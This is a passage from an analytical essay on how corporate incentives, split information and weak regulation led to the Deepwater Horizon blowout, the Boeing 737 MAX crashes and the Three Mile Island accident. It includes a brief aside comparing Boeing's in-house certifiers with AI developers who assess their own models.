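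Waiting for the cement test would have taken even less time, a few hours, though a bad result could have meant a much longer delay. Halliburton had lightened the cement with nitrogen bubbles so that it would not crack the rock, and such cement can turn porous if the bubbles merge before it sets. The final stability test probably began at about 2 a.m. on 18 April and needed 48 hours. Halliburton finished pumping at 12:40 a.m. on the 20th, a little over an hour before the result was due.

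A team that could examine the cement with sound waves had been on the rig for at least a day. BP sent it home because no fluid had leaked into the rock during pumping. That was good evidence that the rock had not cracked again, the danger the engineers had been thinking about since 9 April, but it was little evidence that the cement had sealed the well.

BP also chose the depth of the second plug by solving one problem at a time. It wanted to hang 3,000 feet of pipe in the well so its weight would push a locking device into place. BP's specialist in these devices said he had recommended a depth of about 1,300 feet, using heavier pipe. A plug at that depth would have left more mud in the well to hold back the oil.

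Nobody seems to have added up these risks. BP had outside experts review a well's design before drilling, but it let the team make most decisions after that. The team's risk register listed effects on time and cost but not safety. The plan for sealing the well changed repeatedly in the last eight days and reached the rig on the morning of the blowout. On 17 April, Guide warned his manager that the supervisors on the rig felt they were "flying by the seat of" their pants. His manager replied that they had to stay positive until the well was finished, and later said he had taken the message for passing frustration.

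By then BP had spent more than $142 million on a well it had budgeted at $96 million, and it was at least 38 days behind schedule. Almost everyone the lawyers interviewed denied feeling rushed, but the lawyers thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had some effect, "conscious or unconscious". BP's own investigation doesn't resolve this because it excluded budgetary issues. Its leader testified at the trial that he and the chief executive had decided on that exclusion when they set its scope (Carrier Management, 2013).

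Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)* puts the total for claims, settlements and clean-up at more than $42 billion. BP's own estimate had reached about $65 billion by early 2018. If drilling cost a million dollars a day, one more day on the rig was worth paying for if it lowered the chance of a $65 billion loss by more than one in 65,000. BP could have seen the value of waiting from a correct estimate of its own risk, even if it cared about no one in the Gulf.

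### What each company knew

Only a few of the 126 people on the rig worked for BP. BP designed the well and gave the orders, Transocean owned the rig and supplied the crew, and Halliburton designed and pumped the cement. Each company had information that the others needed.

Halliburton had tested versions of the cement mix twice in February, and both times the mix was unstable. The company sent BP only one of these results, attached to an email that did not mention the problem, and there is no evidence that anyone at BP examined it. A test in April also failed. Halliburton's staff apparently doubled the sample's preparation time and ran the test again. The National Commission believed BP was never told of the April failure.

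BP had reason to check the cement work. Its engineers had complained for years that the Halliburton engineer responsible for it tended to leave tests until the last minute, and BP had asked Halliburton to replace him. In the meantime, BP's engineers did not go through his work line by line or show the stability results to their own cement expert. The Halliburton engineer never suggested examining the finished cement, explaining that he "was never asked" to.

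Transocean knew of an earlier near miss that revealed the fault behind the Macondo blowout. On 23 December 2009, one of its North Sea crews was replacing heavy fluid with seawater after a successful pressure test. The tested barrier failed and mud shot onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean prepared a presentation warning that "[t]ested barriers can fail". On 14 April 2010, six days before the Macondo blowout, it sent a detailed notice only to its North Sea crews. It had posted a shorter notice online where the Deepwater Horizon's crew could have found it, but there is no sign that anyone on the rig saw it.

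The men who had to interpret the pressure test had not heard about the North Sea incident or most of the concerns about the cement, both of which were good reasons to suspect a leak. One of BP's two supervisors was new to the rig, and neither BP nor Transocean had formally trained its people to interpret the test. BP's supervisors deferred to the crew's experience. After the disaster, Transocean argued that its crew were "tradesmen" who were not qualified to judge the result.

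BP had also agreed in its contracts to cover most pollution claims against its contractors, and in 2012 the federal court largely upheld those terms. Transocean and Halliburton still risked their reputations, and Transocean also risked its rig and the lives of its crew. But Halliburton, which pumped the cement, did not expect to pay for most of the damage if the cement failed.

In September 2014, federal judge Carl Barbier assigned 67 percent of the fault to BP, 30 percent to Transocean and 3 percent to Halliburton. He found BP reckless and the other two negligent. He gave weight to a phone call on the evening of the blowout, in which a BP supervisor told an engineer on shore about the strange reading. Neither of them stopped the work. The National Commission had thought that nobody on the rig consulted anyone on shore about the reading.

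### Counting the wrong accidents

BP had suffered a major accident five years earlier. In March 2005 workers overfilled a tower at its refinery in Texas City, and the escaping fuel exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The federal Chemical Safety Board urged BP to set up an independent panel, which was led by James Baker, a former Secretary of State. The panel reported in 2007 that BP had taken its falling injury rate as a sign that its refineries were controlling their major hazards.

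This confuses personal safety, which means preventing everyday injuries such as falls and crushed fingers, with process safety, which means preventing rare major accidents such as explosions. Handrails and safety glasses do a lot for personal safety but almost nothing for process safety. A large site has enough small injuries for a manager to see within a year whether personal safety is improving. But it may go thirty years without an explosion, whether or not anyone maintains the equipment that prevents one. A company can therefore lower its injury rate and reward its managers for doing so while its risk of an explosion rises.

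BP responded to Texas City by building a new system for managing major risks across the company. But the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) found that the introduction of this system had lagged behind the planning and drilling of Macondo, and that BP did not carry out its own process for assessing major accident risks there. BP's 2009 safety figures for the Gulf showed no deaths and few injuries, but the rows for overdue equipment inspections and completed assessments of major accident risk had no numbers.

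Pay followed the same pattern. Senior drilling staff could earn bonuses of more than $100,000 on top of salaries above $200,000, based partly on their performance reviews. The Chief Counsel's Report found that BP measured drilling in these reviews by cost and by the days taken to drill 10,000 feet. The reviews listed safety first, but BP measured it mainly by injuries and safety meetings. In Guide's 2009 review, BP praised him for championing a culture in which "every dollar counts", although it had told him in his mid-year review to raise safety performance to the level of his drilling performance.

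A manager who skipped a useful check would thus have looked more efficient, and his safety score would have stayed the same unless the well blew out. If nothing goes wrong for years, people may come to see skipping the check as normal, which sociologists call normalization of deviance.

Transocean required every worker on its rigs to hand in a card each day describing safe or unsafe behaviour. The cards helped catch visible lapses such as missing safety glasses, but workers could not see failing cement from the deck. Some workers told the Chemical Safety Board that they had seen people fired over a bad card, which gave the crew a reason to report trivial things or nothing. On the day of the blowout, BP and Transocean executives were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. The following year, Transocean told its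 shareholders that, despite the deaths, 2010 had been its best year for safety.

### Did BP bet the company?

By June 2010 the blowout of a well that was supposed to cost $96 million had put BP's survival in doubt. Its shares had lost about half their value, it had cancelled its dividend, and it had agreed to put $20 billion into a compensation fund. Tony Hayward, then its chief executive, later said that the company had been unable to borrow in the markets.

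Yet nobody had been asked to approve a risk to the whole company. The National Commission could not say whether anyone had consciously chosen a more dangerous option to save money. Judge Barbier went further and found that BP had consciously disregarded known risks. Even if he was right, a person can knowingly accept worse cement without imagining that it will endanger the company.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a well has four barriers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. All four will fail together in 1 in 10,000 wells. If four people each save a day by making a different barrier three times as likely to fail, each decision alone would raise the risk to 3 in 10,000, but together they raise it to 81 in 10,000.

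Macondo was probably worse than this, because the barriers depended on one another. Examining the cement may have seemed unnecessary when a pressure test was coming. Once the crew believed the test had succeeded, they seem to have relaxed, just when they had removed most of the mud and needed to watch the well most closely.

People on shore, whom an explosion on the rig could not hurt, made seven of the nine decisions. Perhaps some of them would have taken more care on board. But men on the rig made the other two when they accepted the pressure test and neglected to measure the returning fluid, and several of those who handled the well that night died in the explosion. They had as much reason as anyone to get it right, but they lacked training, information and an independent person to question their explanation.

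A 1990 statute also capped an offshore operator's liability for damage from a spill at $75 million, though the operator had to pay the whole cost of cleaning up. Nothing in the National Commission's account of the decisions suggests that anyone thought about the cap, though it could have made BP care less about the fishermen and hotel owners a spill would ruin. It would also have been poor protection, because it does not apply to a company that is grossly negligent or breaks federal safety rules. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Report cites decisions, multiple causes for Macondo well blowout, oil spill* reports that a federal investigation concluded that all three companies had broken such rules. BP waived the cap in 2010.

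The liability cap may matter more for a small operator. BP could pay tens of billions of dollars, but a company worth $500 million could not have paid the damages from a spill this size, with or without a cap.

### One bad operator?

After the spill, other oil companies blamed BP alone, according to Mother Jones (2011). They had reason to, since BP had already had an explosion at its Texas City refinery, and a 2008 internal review had warned that its Gulf staff did not fully understand the risk of major accidents. The National Commission also held up as models the safety cultures that the heads of ExxonMobil and Shell had described to it. If BP was simply a bad company, we may learn little from its failure about well-run ones.

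The National Commission concluded that the root causes were "systemic" and might well produce another blowout without major reform. Transocean and Halliburton served much of the industry, so other operators depended on the same crews and cement laboratories. The North Sea near-miss occurred on a well Transocean was drilling for Shell. In August 2009, another company's Montara well blew out off northern Australia, also after its crew had cemented the final pipe, and leaked for ten weeks. Rafael Moure-Eraso, who chaired the Chemical Safety Board, said in Insurance Journal (2012) that several of the board's investigations had found companies watching injury rates while "virtually overlooking" process safety.

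This evidence shows that BP's weaknesses were common, though not that they were equally bad everywhere, and BP may well have been worse than its best rivals. But the claim that a company's interest in survival makes rules unnecessary has to hold for badly run companies too. BP had as strong an interest in surviving as Shell did, and that interest had not made it well run, even after fifteen people died at Texas City.

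Few government rules constrained BP's decisions. The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, did not require a negative pressure test. It normally required the second cement plug to be within 1,000 feet of the seabed, but when BP asked to put it more than three times as deep, an official agreed in less than 90 minutes. According to the Chief Counsel's Report, the agency also had a financial incentive to promote drilling, which conflicted with its duty to make drilling safe.

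### Oversight since the blowout

The government broke up the Minerals Management Service, and since 2011 the bureau that enforces safety has been separate from the one that leases out the seabed. Operators must now run a formal safety management system, which was previously voluntary. The National Commission's *Deep Water* recommendations called for an industry safety body modelled on the nuclear industry's own inspectorate and independent of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' lobby. But the institute itself set up the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011.

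Six years after the blowout, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2016) said that the changes still put too little of the burden of reducing risk on companies and gave the regulator too little power to act before an accident, and that "a culture of minimal regulatory compliance continues". The month the Board reported, the government issued stricter rules for blowout preventers and well monitoring. The Trump administration relaxed some of them in 2019, and the Biden administration tightened several again in 2023. Congress has never removed the liability cap, though inflation adjustments had raised it to about $168 million by 2023.

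## Boeing and the 737 MAX

BP made most of its choices at Macondo with little government interference. Aircraft makers have less freedom, because a new model cannot carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies it as safe. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and all 346 people on the two planes died. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manual.

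Much of the evidence comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its conclusions about blame are one party's. But the staff had two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's internal emails and test results.

### Why Boeing kept the old design

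In December 2010 Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines meant to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. Boeing waited at first. James Albaugh, who ran its commercial aircraft division, told employees the next month that he did not expect Boeing to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred to build a completely new small aircraft, which might be ready towards the end of the decade.

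American Airlines changed Boeing's mind. The airline had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, but in the spring of 2011 its chief executive phoned Boeing's to warn him that American was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. (The committee took this from the New York Times.) In July American ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus, half of them A320neos, and agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing had not yet formally decided to build. Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following month.

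An industry analyst estimated at the time that a new aircraft would cost about $10 billion to develop and a re-engined 737 about $3 billion. Boeing was also losing tens of millions of dollars on each 787 Dreamliner it built, so it badly needed an aircraft that would soon make money. The decision to re-engine was not reckless in itself, and Airbus had just made the same one. It also paid off at first. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the MAX by the time the FAA certified it, and Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each one it delivered.

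### Keeping pilots out of the simulator

An airline that already flies 737s saves money if its pilots can move to a new version without much retraining. Simulator sessions take pilots off duty, and some airlines had no suitable simulator. The FAA has five levels of training for pilots switching between versions, from A, which only requires reading printed material, up to E. Boeing wanted the MAX to require Level B training, which pilots could complete on a computer. The chief project engineer told the committee that Level B was a "design objective".

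Boeing had also agreed, in a contract signed in December 2011, to cut the price of each MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Based on Moody's figures, the rebate would have cut Boeing's profit on each aircraft by about 7 or 8 percent.

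The training goal began to affect the design. In 2013 an engineer suggested fitting the MAX with a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed by computer so that pilots can check it against the measured speed. The 787 already had one. Managers refused because of the cost and because the indicator might have led the FAA to require simulator training.

In July 2014 Boeing announced that 737 pilots would not need a simulator course for the MAX. The FAA was still questioning that assumption and did not provisionally agree until two years later. It then estimated that the computer training would take about two hours. When some foreign airlines asked for simulator training anyway in 2017, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 opposed it and talked at least one out of it. He later told a colleague that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

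### How MCAS worked

The 737 sits low to the ground, so the new engines were too big to hang where the old ones had been. Boeing mounted them higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to correct this.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. When a sensor's reading was too high, MCAS brought the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

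Boeing recognised early that MCAS might prevent it from getting Level B. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes, calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact".

On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful, letting it move the stabilizer further at low speed, when slower airflow over the tail makes a given movement less effective. Boeing needed the change to satisfy the FAA's rules on how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

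After the redesign, Boeing did not reassess what would happen if parts of the system failed. The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS acted on the reading from only one. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a sensor gives a badly wrong reading on one flight in 100,000. If MCAS acted only when both sensors agreed, and they failed independently, a false activation would require both to be wrong at once, which would happen on one flight in 10 billion.

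Boeing let MCAS depend on a single sensor because it expected pilots to correct any malfunction. For the same reason, it did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, which would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. Relying on pilots was risky because Boeing had not told them that MCAS existed.

FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond to this kind of malfunction within four seconds. But in November 2012 one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and he described the result as "catastrophic". He presumably knew that MCAS existed, but airline pilots would not. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The company told the committee that it had found no record of giving any of them to the FAA, and that the rules had not required it to.

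Several employees noticed the danger. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set MCAS off. After a test flight in June 2016, another asked whether MCAS's ability to activate repeatedly was a safety issue. A colleague answered that he did not think so, except that a pilot might fight the software and over time end up with the stabilizer badly out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

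Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, was one of the two managers who approved the redesign. He told the committee that he had not known at the time that MCAS used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken so long to react. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him. As at Macondo, the people who made the decision lacked worrying information that others had.

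Boeing also knew that a relevant warning did not work. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on more than 80 percent of the fleet because the software had tied it to an optional display. Boeing noticed this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault, and the manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

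### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA did not check every part of the MAX itself. Its Organization Designation Authorization programme, set up in 2005, lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, an arrangement known as delegated certification. Boeing paid the employees who did this work, called "authorized representatives", but they were supposed to represent the FAA.

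The case for delegation resembles the case for relying on a firm's interest in survival, since the people who build an aircraft know it better than an outside inspector could. Boeing's employees did know the aircraft better. The employee who asked about the single sensor in 2015 was an authorized representative, as was one who warned in 2016 about faulty readings and how pilots would cope with repeated activation. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test.

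The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of these representatives told the FAA what they knew. Some raised their concerns inside Boeing, where colleagues dismissed them. One representative had agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS, and another agreed to put off repairing the alert. The committee acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules, because representatives often had no duty to inform the agency.

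The representatives Boeing employed to act for the regulator also had reason to keep quiet, because they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a survey Boeing ran in 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. This dependence may also be a problem when AI developers assess their own models.

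The FAA had weaknesses of its own. Its managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, for example over protection against lightning on the 787. The agency also let Boeing build the MAX without a system that ranks warnings by urgency, accepting that one would be impractical and expensive to install. Such a system, which every other Boeing airliner had, might have made the alarms in the two cockpits less confusing.

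FAA penalties gave Boeing little reason to change. In 2015 the agency settled 13 enforcement cases against the company for $12 million, with another $24 million due if Boeing broke the agreement. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations.

Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, because an aircraft that met every requirement had crashed twice in five months. The crashes don't show that regulation is useless, because delegation had left the FAA relying on Boeing for information, and the agency did not fully understand how MCAS worked before the first crash.

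### Between the crashes

On 28 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly installed, refurbished angle-of-attack sensor. The sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer's motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

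The next morning a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while they struggled to bring it back up. The aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing identified the fault quickly. On 6 November, eight days after the crash, it issued a bulletin to pilots about false sensor readings that could drive the nose down. The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. Neither document named MCAS, although the FAA had included the name in a draft and then deleted it. Boeing described the software to airlines on 10 November, after they asked about it.

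The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving the software unchanged. It completed the estimate on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal, and assumed that 4,800 MAX aircraft would eventually fly. Without a fix, it expected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, which could kill more than 2,900 people. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* (2019), a Dow Jones story, puts this at about one fatal crash every two or three years. It adds that neither Boeing nor the FAA had indicated publicly that the risk was so high.

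The FAA nevertheless let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. It seems to have believed its directive would protect passengers in the meantime. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the agency concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow the directive and react within ten seconds.

At one crash every two or three years, the chance of a crash in the 97 days from 3 December to 10 March was roughly one in ten. It should have been lower, because only a few hundred of the 4,800 aircraft were flying. A one-in-ten chance of losing a full airliner is very high by the standards of modern aviation, though on these figures waiting a few months might have looked tolerable. The estimate also depended heavily on the assumption about crews. If one crew in 100 failing to react in time leads to 15 crashes, then ten in 100 would lead to about 150.

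There were already reasons to doubt that 99 crews in 100 would cope. Of the two crews that had faced the fault, one had crashed and the other had needed a third pilot to save them. The sample was tiny, and neither crew had seen the new instructions, so the FAA could reasonably expect better results from crews that had. But Boeing's test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA this.

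The FAA repeatedly said it lacked the data to justify grounding the fleet. In effect, it required evidence that the aircraft was unsafe before stopping flights, rather than evidence that it was safe before letting them continue. Grounding would have imposed an immediate and visible cost on airlines. Southwest later reportedly lost $67,000 a day for each of its 34 grounded aircraft, or about $2.3 million a day. The benefit of grounding would have been a prevented crash, which nobody could have observed.

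In December Boeing acknowledged to the FAA that before certification it had not tested in a simulator how a combination of failures leading to a false MCAS activation would affect pilots, and that it had not reassessed failures after the 2016 redesign. In January the FAA office that oversees Boeing began its own review of MCAS. A draft dated 8 February questioned some of the assumptions about pilots but found no broken rules and nothing that required correction. Managers were still reviewing the draft when the second aircraft crashed.

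Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, later told the committee that he was not familiar with the details of the crash estimate. He also could not recall discussing the MAX with Boeing between the crashes, though emails show that a senior Boeing official had arranged to phone him in January about Lion Air.

On 30 January 2019 Boeing wrote to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid and that adding the software did not affect flight safety. It recommended Level A training on MCAS, which meant pilots would only have to read about it. The FAA replied on 1 March that the revised software might require more training, and warned Boeing that it was proceeding at its own risk.

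Nine days later, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Boeing had far more to lose from a second crash than from a few months without deliveries. The most likely explanation for its conduct is that its managers believed pilots could cope. They may also have feared that asking for more training would look like admitting they had been wrong before the first crash. Investors do not seem to have pushed them to be more careful. Boeing's shares rose from $383 three weeks before the first crash to $440 nine days before the second.

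### What Boeing paid

An Indonesian diver also died while recovering bodies from the sea. By January 2020 Boeing put the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, and the MAX was still grounded that September. At $19 billion, paying Southwest the full $400 million rebate would have been worthwhile for Boeing if simulator training had lowered the chance of such a disaster by a little over two percentage points. Boeing does not seem to have made this comparison, which is rough because other airlines might have bought fewer aircraft.

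The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA over MCAS, but agreed not to take the company to trial if it paid a settlement and improved its safeguards against fraud. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused door opening) came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. In May the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), written by a lawyer for the victims' families, presents the accident as proof that Boeing had not kept its safety promises.

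Boeing agreed to plead guilty in 2024, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the terms. After Donald Trump returned to office, the Justice Department dropped its demand for a guilty plea and asked the judge to dismiss the charge. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that prosecutors thought a jury might acquit the company.

In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion. Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026) breaks this down into $444.5 million for the victims' families, a $243.6 million fine, and $455 million, about 40 percent of the total, for Boeing's own compliance, safety and quality programmes.

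O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He wrote that the deal did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe, but that he had no authority to block it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026 and refused to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

On 12 August 2026 an American jury ordered Boeing to pay $29 million to the family of an Irish engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Lecourrier.vn's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026). The case was the third of its kind to go before a jury, according to Law360's *Boeing, UN Worker's Family Set For 3rd Ethiopian Air Trial*. In a separate case, an appeals court ruled that shareholders who accuse Boeing of hiding safety problems had not met the standard for suing as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing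 Investor Case*.

Boeing's factories showed signs of trouble before the door plug failure. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that builds the MAX, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that he hesitated to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met, Pierson said that the military would stop production over problems like these. According to Pierson, the programme head replied that the military "is not a profit-making organization". Boeing then increased production. In 2020, with the MAX grounded, it found debris in the fuel tanks of dozens of undelivered aircraft.

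In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations, some connected with the door plug. The fine would be about a quarter of what Moody's estimated Boeing earned on a single MAX. The FAA also accused Boeing of interfering with the independence of safety officials, which had been a central problem in the certification of the MAX.

### Shareholders or engineering

Many critics trace the crashes to a change in what Boeing valued. Harry Stonecipher became Boeing's president after it merged with McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in 1997. He later said he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing was "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks and $17.4 billion on dividends between 2013 and 2019, and argued that this may have left too little for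 testing and safety analysis.

Boeing's payments to shareholders would have covered the estimated $10 billion cost of a new aircraft six times over, but they don't show that it chose the MAX in order to make those payments. A new aircraft would have taken most of the decade, and American Airlines was ready to buy from Airbus in 2011, so developing one would have lost Boeing those orders whether or not it cared about its share price.

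A shortage of money also does not easily explain why MCAS relied on a single sensor, since every MAX already carried two. The case for an engineering error is stronger here. Boeing's engineers expected pilots to recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds, as FAA guidance also assumed. They had made a comparable mistake on the 787, a completely new aircraft. After two of its batteries caught fire in 2013, American accident investigators found that Boeing had not considered the most severe effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had not noticed.

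Some people place more of the blame on the airlines. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and Indonesian investigators found that photographs supposedly showing the sensor's installation were of a different aircraft. A whistleblower accused Ethiopian Airlines of faulty repairs and inaccurate records. But both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. Even if the crews made mistakes, Boeing had made the aircraft's safety depend on pilots avoiding them. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told Congress that designers should not leave "inadvertent traps" for pilots to overcome.

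An honest mistake about pilots' reaction times does not explain why Boeing misled the FAA. Boeing played down MCAS in 2013 explicitly to avoid extra certification and training, and in 2024 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to defraud the agency. But people can hide something to save money without believing that it will kill anyone, and nothing in the committee's evidence suggests that Boeing's managers expected a crash.

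The two explanations fit together. Boeing could sell the MAX without simulator training only if pilots would handle a malfunction correctly without practising, so the assumption that they would was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the company. Anyone who took the ten-second test seriously would have had to argue for more training or a different design, either of which threatened the programme's goals. Employees therefore had good reasons to leave the assumption alone, without anyone having to decide that money mattered more than lives.

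Boeing gave Teal restricted stock options after the MAX's first flight in 2016, to thank him for keeping to the schedule. Options lose value when the company's shares fall, so he also had a financial interest in the aircraft's safety. He could see whether the programme was on time, but he said nobody had told him about the ten-second test.

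## Three Mile Island and the industry's own inspectorate

Boeing left its regulator and its pilots unaware of a danger that some of its own staff had noticed. Four decades earlier, a reactor manufacturer had similarly failed to pass on a warning that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power station. Afraid for their own survival, the nuclear companies then set up an inspectorate to police one another, which the banks, BP and Boeing had not done. The inspectorate seems to have made the nuclear companies more careful.

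### The stuck valve

At Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, water carried heat away from the uranium fuel in the reactor's core. The plant kept this water at about 150 times normal air pressure to stop it boiling. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps in another part of Unit 2 stopped, and the water could no longer shed its heat. The pressure rose, a relief valve opened, and the reactor shut itself down within seconds, as its designers had intended. But nuclear fuel stays hot long after a shutdown, so the core still needed water.

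The valve should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the controls sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve actually closed. The operators saw that the light was out and thought the valve was shut.

Emergency pumps started automatically and forced about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling pipes. That level was rising even though the reactor was losing water, because the falling pressure had let water in the reactor boil and the steam pushed water up into the tank. The operators had learned in training not to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They turned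 off one emergency pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes. At 6:22 a.m., the operators closed a second valve behind the stuck one, as a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested. By then the water around much of the core had boiled away. The core was never completely uncovered, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), but the water dropped far enough to destroy it. Engineers later found that about half the fuel had melted. The building around the reactor held, and little radiation escaped.

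A presidential commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, published its report in October 1979. It concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. It also thought they had been badly served by their training, their procedures, the layout of the control room and the industry's failure to learn from earlier incidents.

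### The warning that stopped at the manufacturer

The most important of those incidents happened eighteen months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. On 24 September 1977 the same kind of relief valve stuck open. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, traced the failure to a relay missing from the valve's control circuit. The water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators cut off the emergency water, just as the crew at Three Mile Island would. They noticed the open valve after about twenty minutes and closed off the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 percent of full power, so the fuel was producing little heat and was not damaged.

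Joseph Kelly, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer who looked into the incident, wrote to colleagues in November 1977 asking whether the company should give its customers clearer instructions. One colleague replied that the operators had acted correctly, given how they had been trained. This was true, and it should have alarmed the company, because it had helped train them.

In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, took up the matter. He wrote that damage to the fuel would have been quite possible, "perhaps probable", if the reactor had been at full power, and he urged the company to tell operators not to turn off the emergency water too soon. Another department worried that following his advice might overfill the system. It sent the question to a manager who regarded it as routine, and nobody settled it. The Kemeny Commission noted that Dunn wrote his memo 13 months before Three Mile Island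 and that no new instructions resulted. An NRC inspector who was also troubled by events at Davis-Besse finally got a meeting with two of the agency's commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

A page of instructions would have cost Babcock & Wilcox almost nothing. Unlike the simulator training that Boeing avoided, it would not have put off customers, so neither greed nor competitive pressure explains the delay very well. The company knew about the precursor and had interpreted it correctly, but the people who understood the danger had to rely on others to issue the instructions, and those others did not see the urgency. The plant's owner, which had the most to lose, never received the warning.

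General Public Utilities, which owned the plant, lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for three months. The clean-up lasted until 1993 and cost about $1 billion, but the company had $300 million of insurance for damage to the plant. The company stopped paying dividends and came close to bankruptcy. Its undamaged reactor next door, which had been shut for refuelling, did not restart until 1985.

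### Hostages of each other

In *Three Mile Island*, J. Samuel Walker, a historian at the NRC, calls the accident the most important event in fifty years of American nuclear regulation. It affected other utilities at once, because the NRC made owners of similar reactors shut them down for changes and stopped licensing new plants for about a year. Most of the public could not tell a well-run reactor from a badly run one, so a utility with an excellent record could still lose its plants because of another utility's mistake. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's study of the industry after the accident, takes its title from this predicament.

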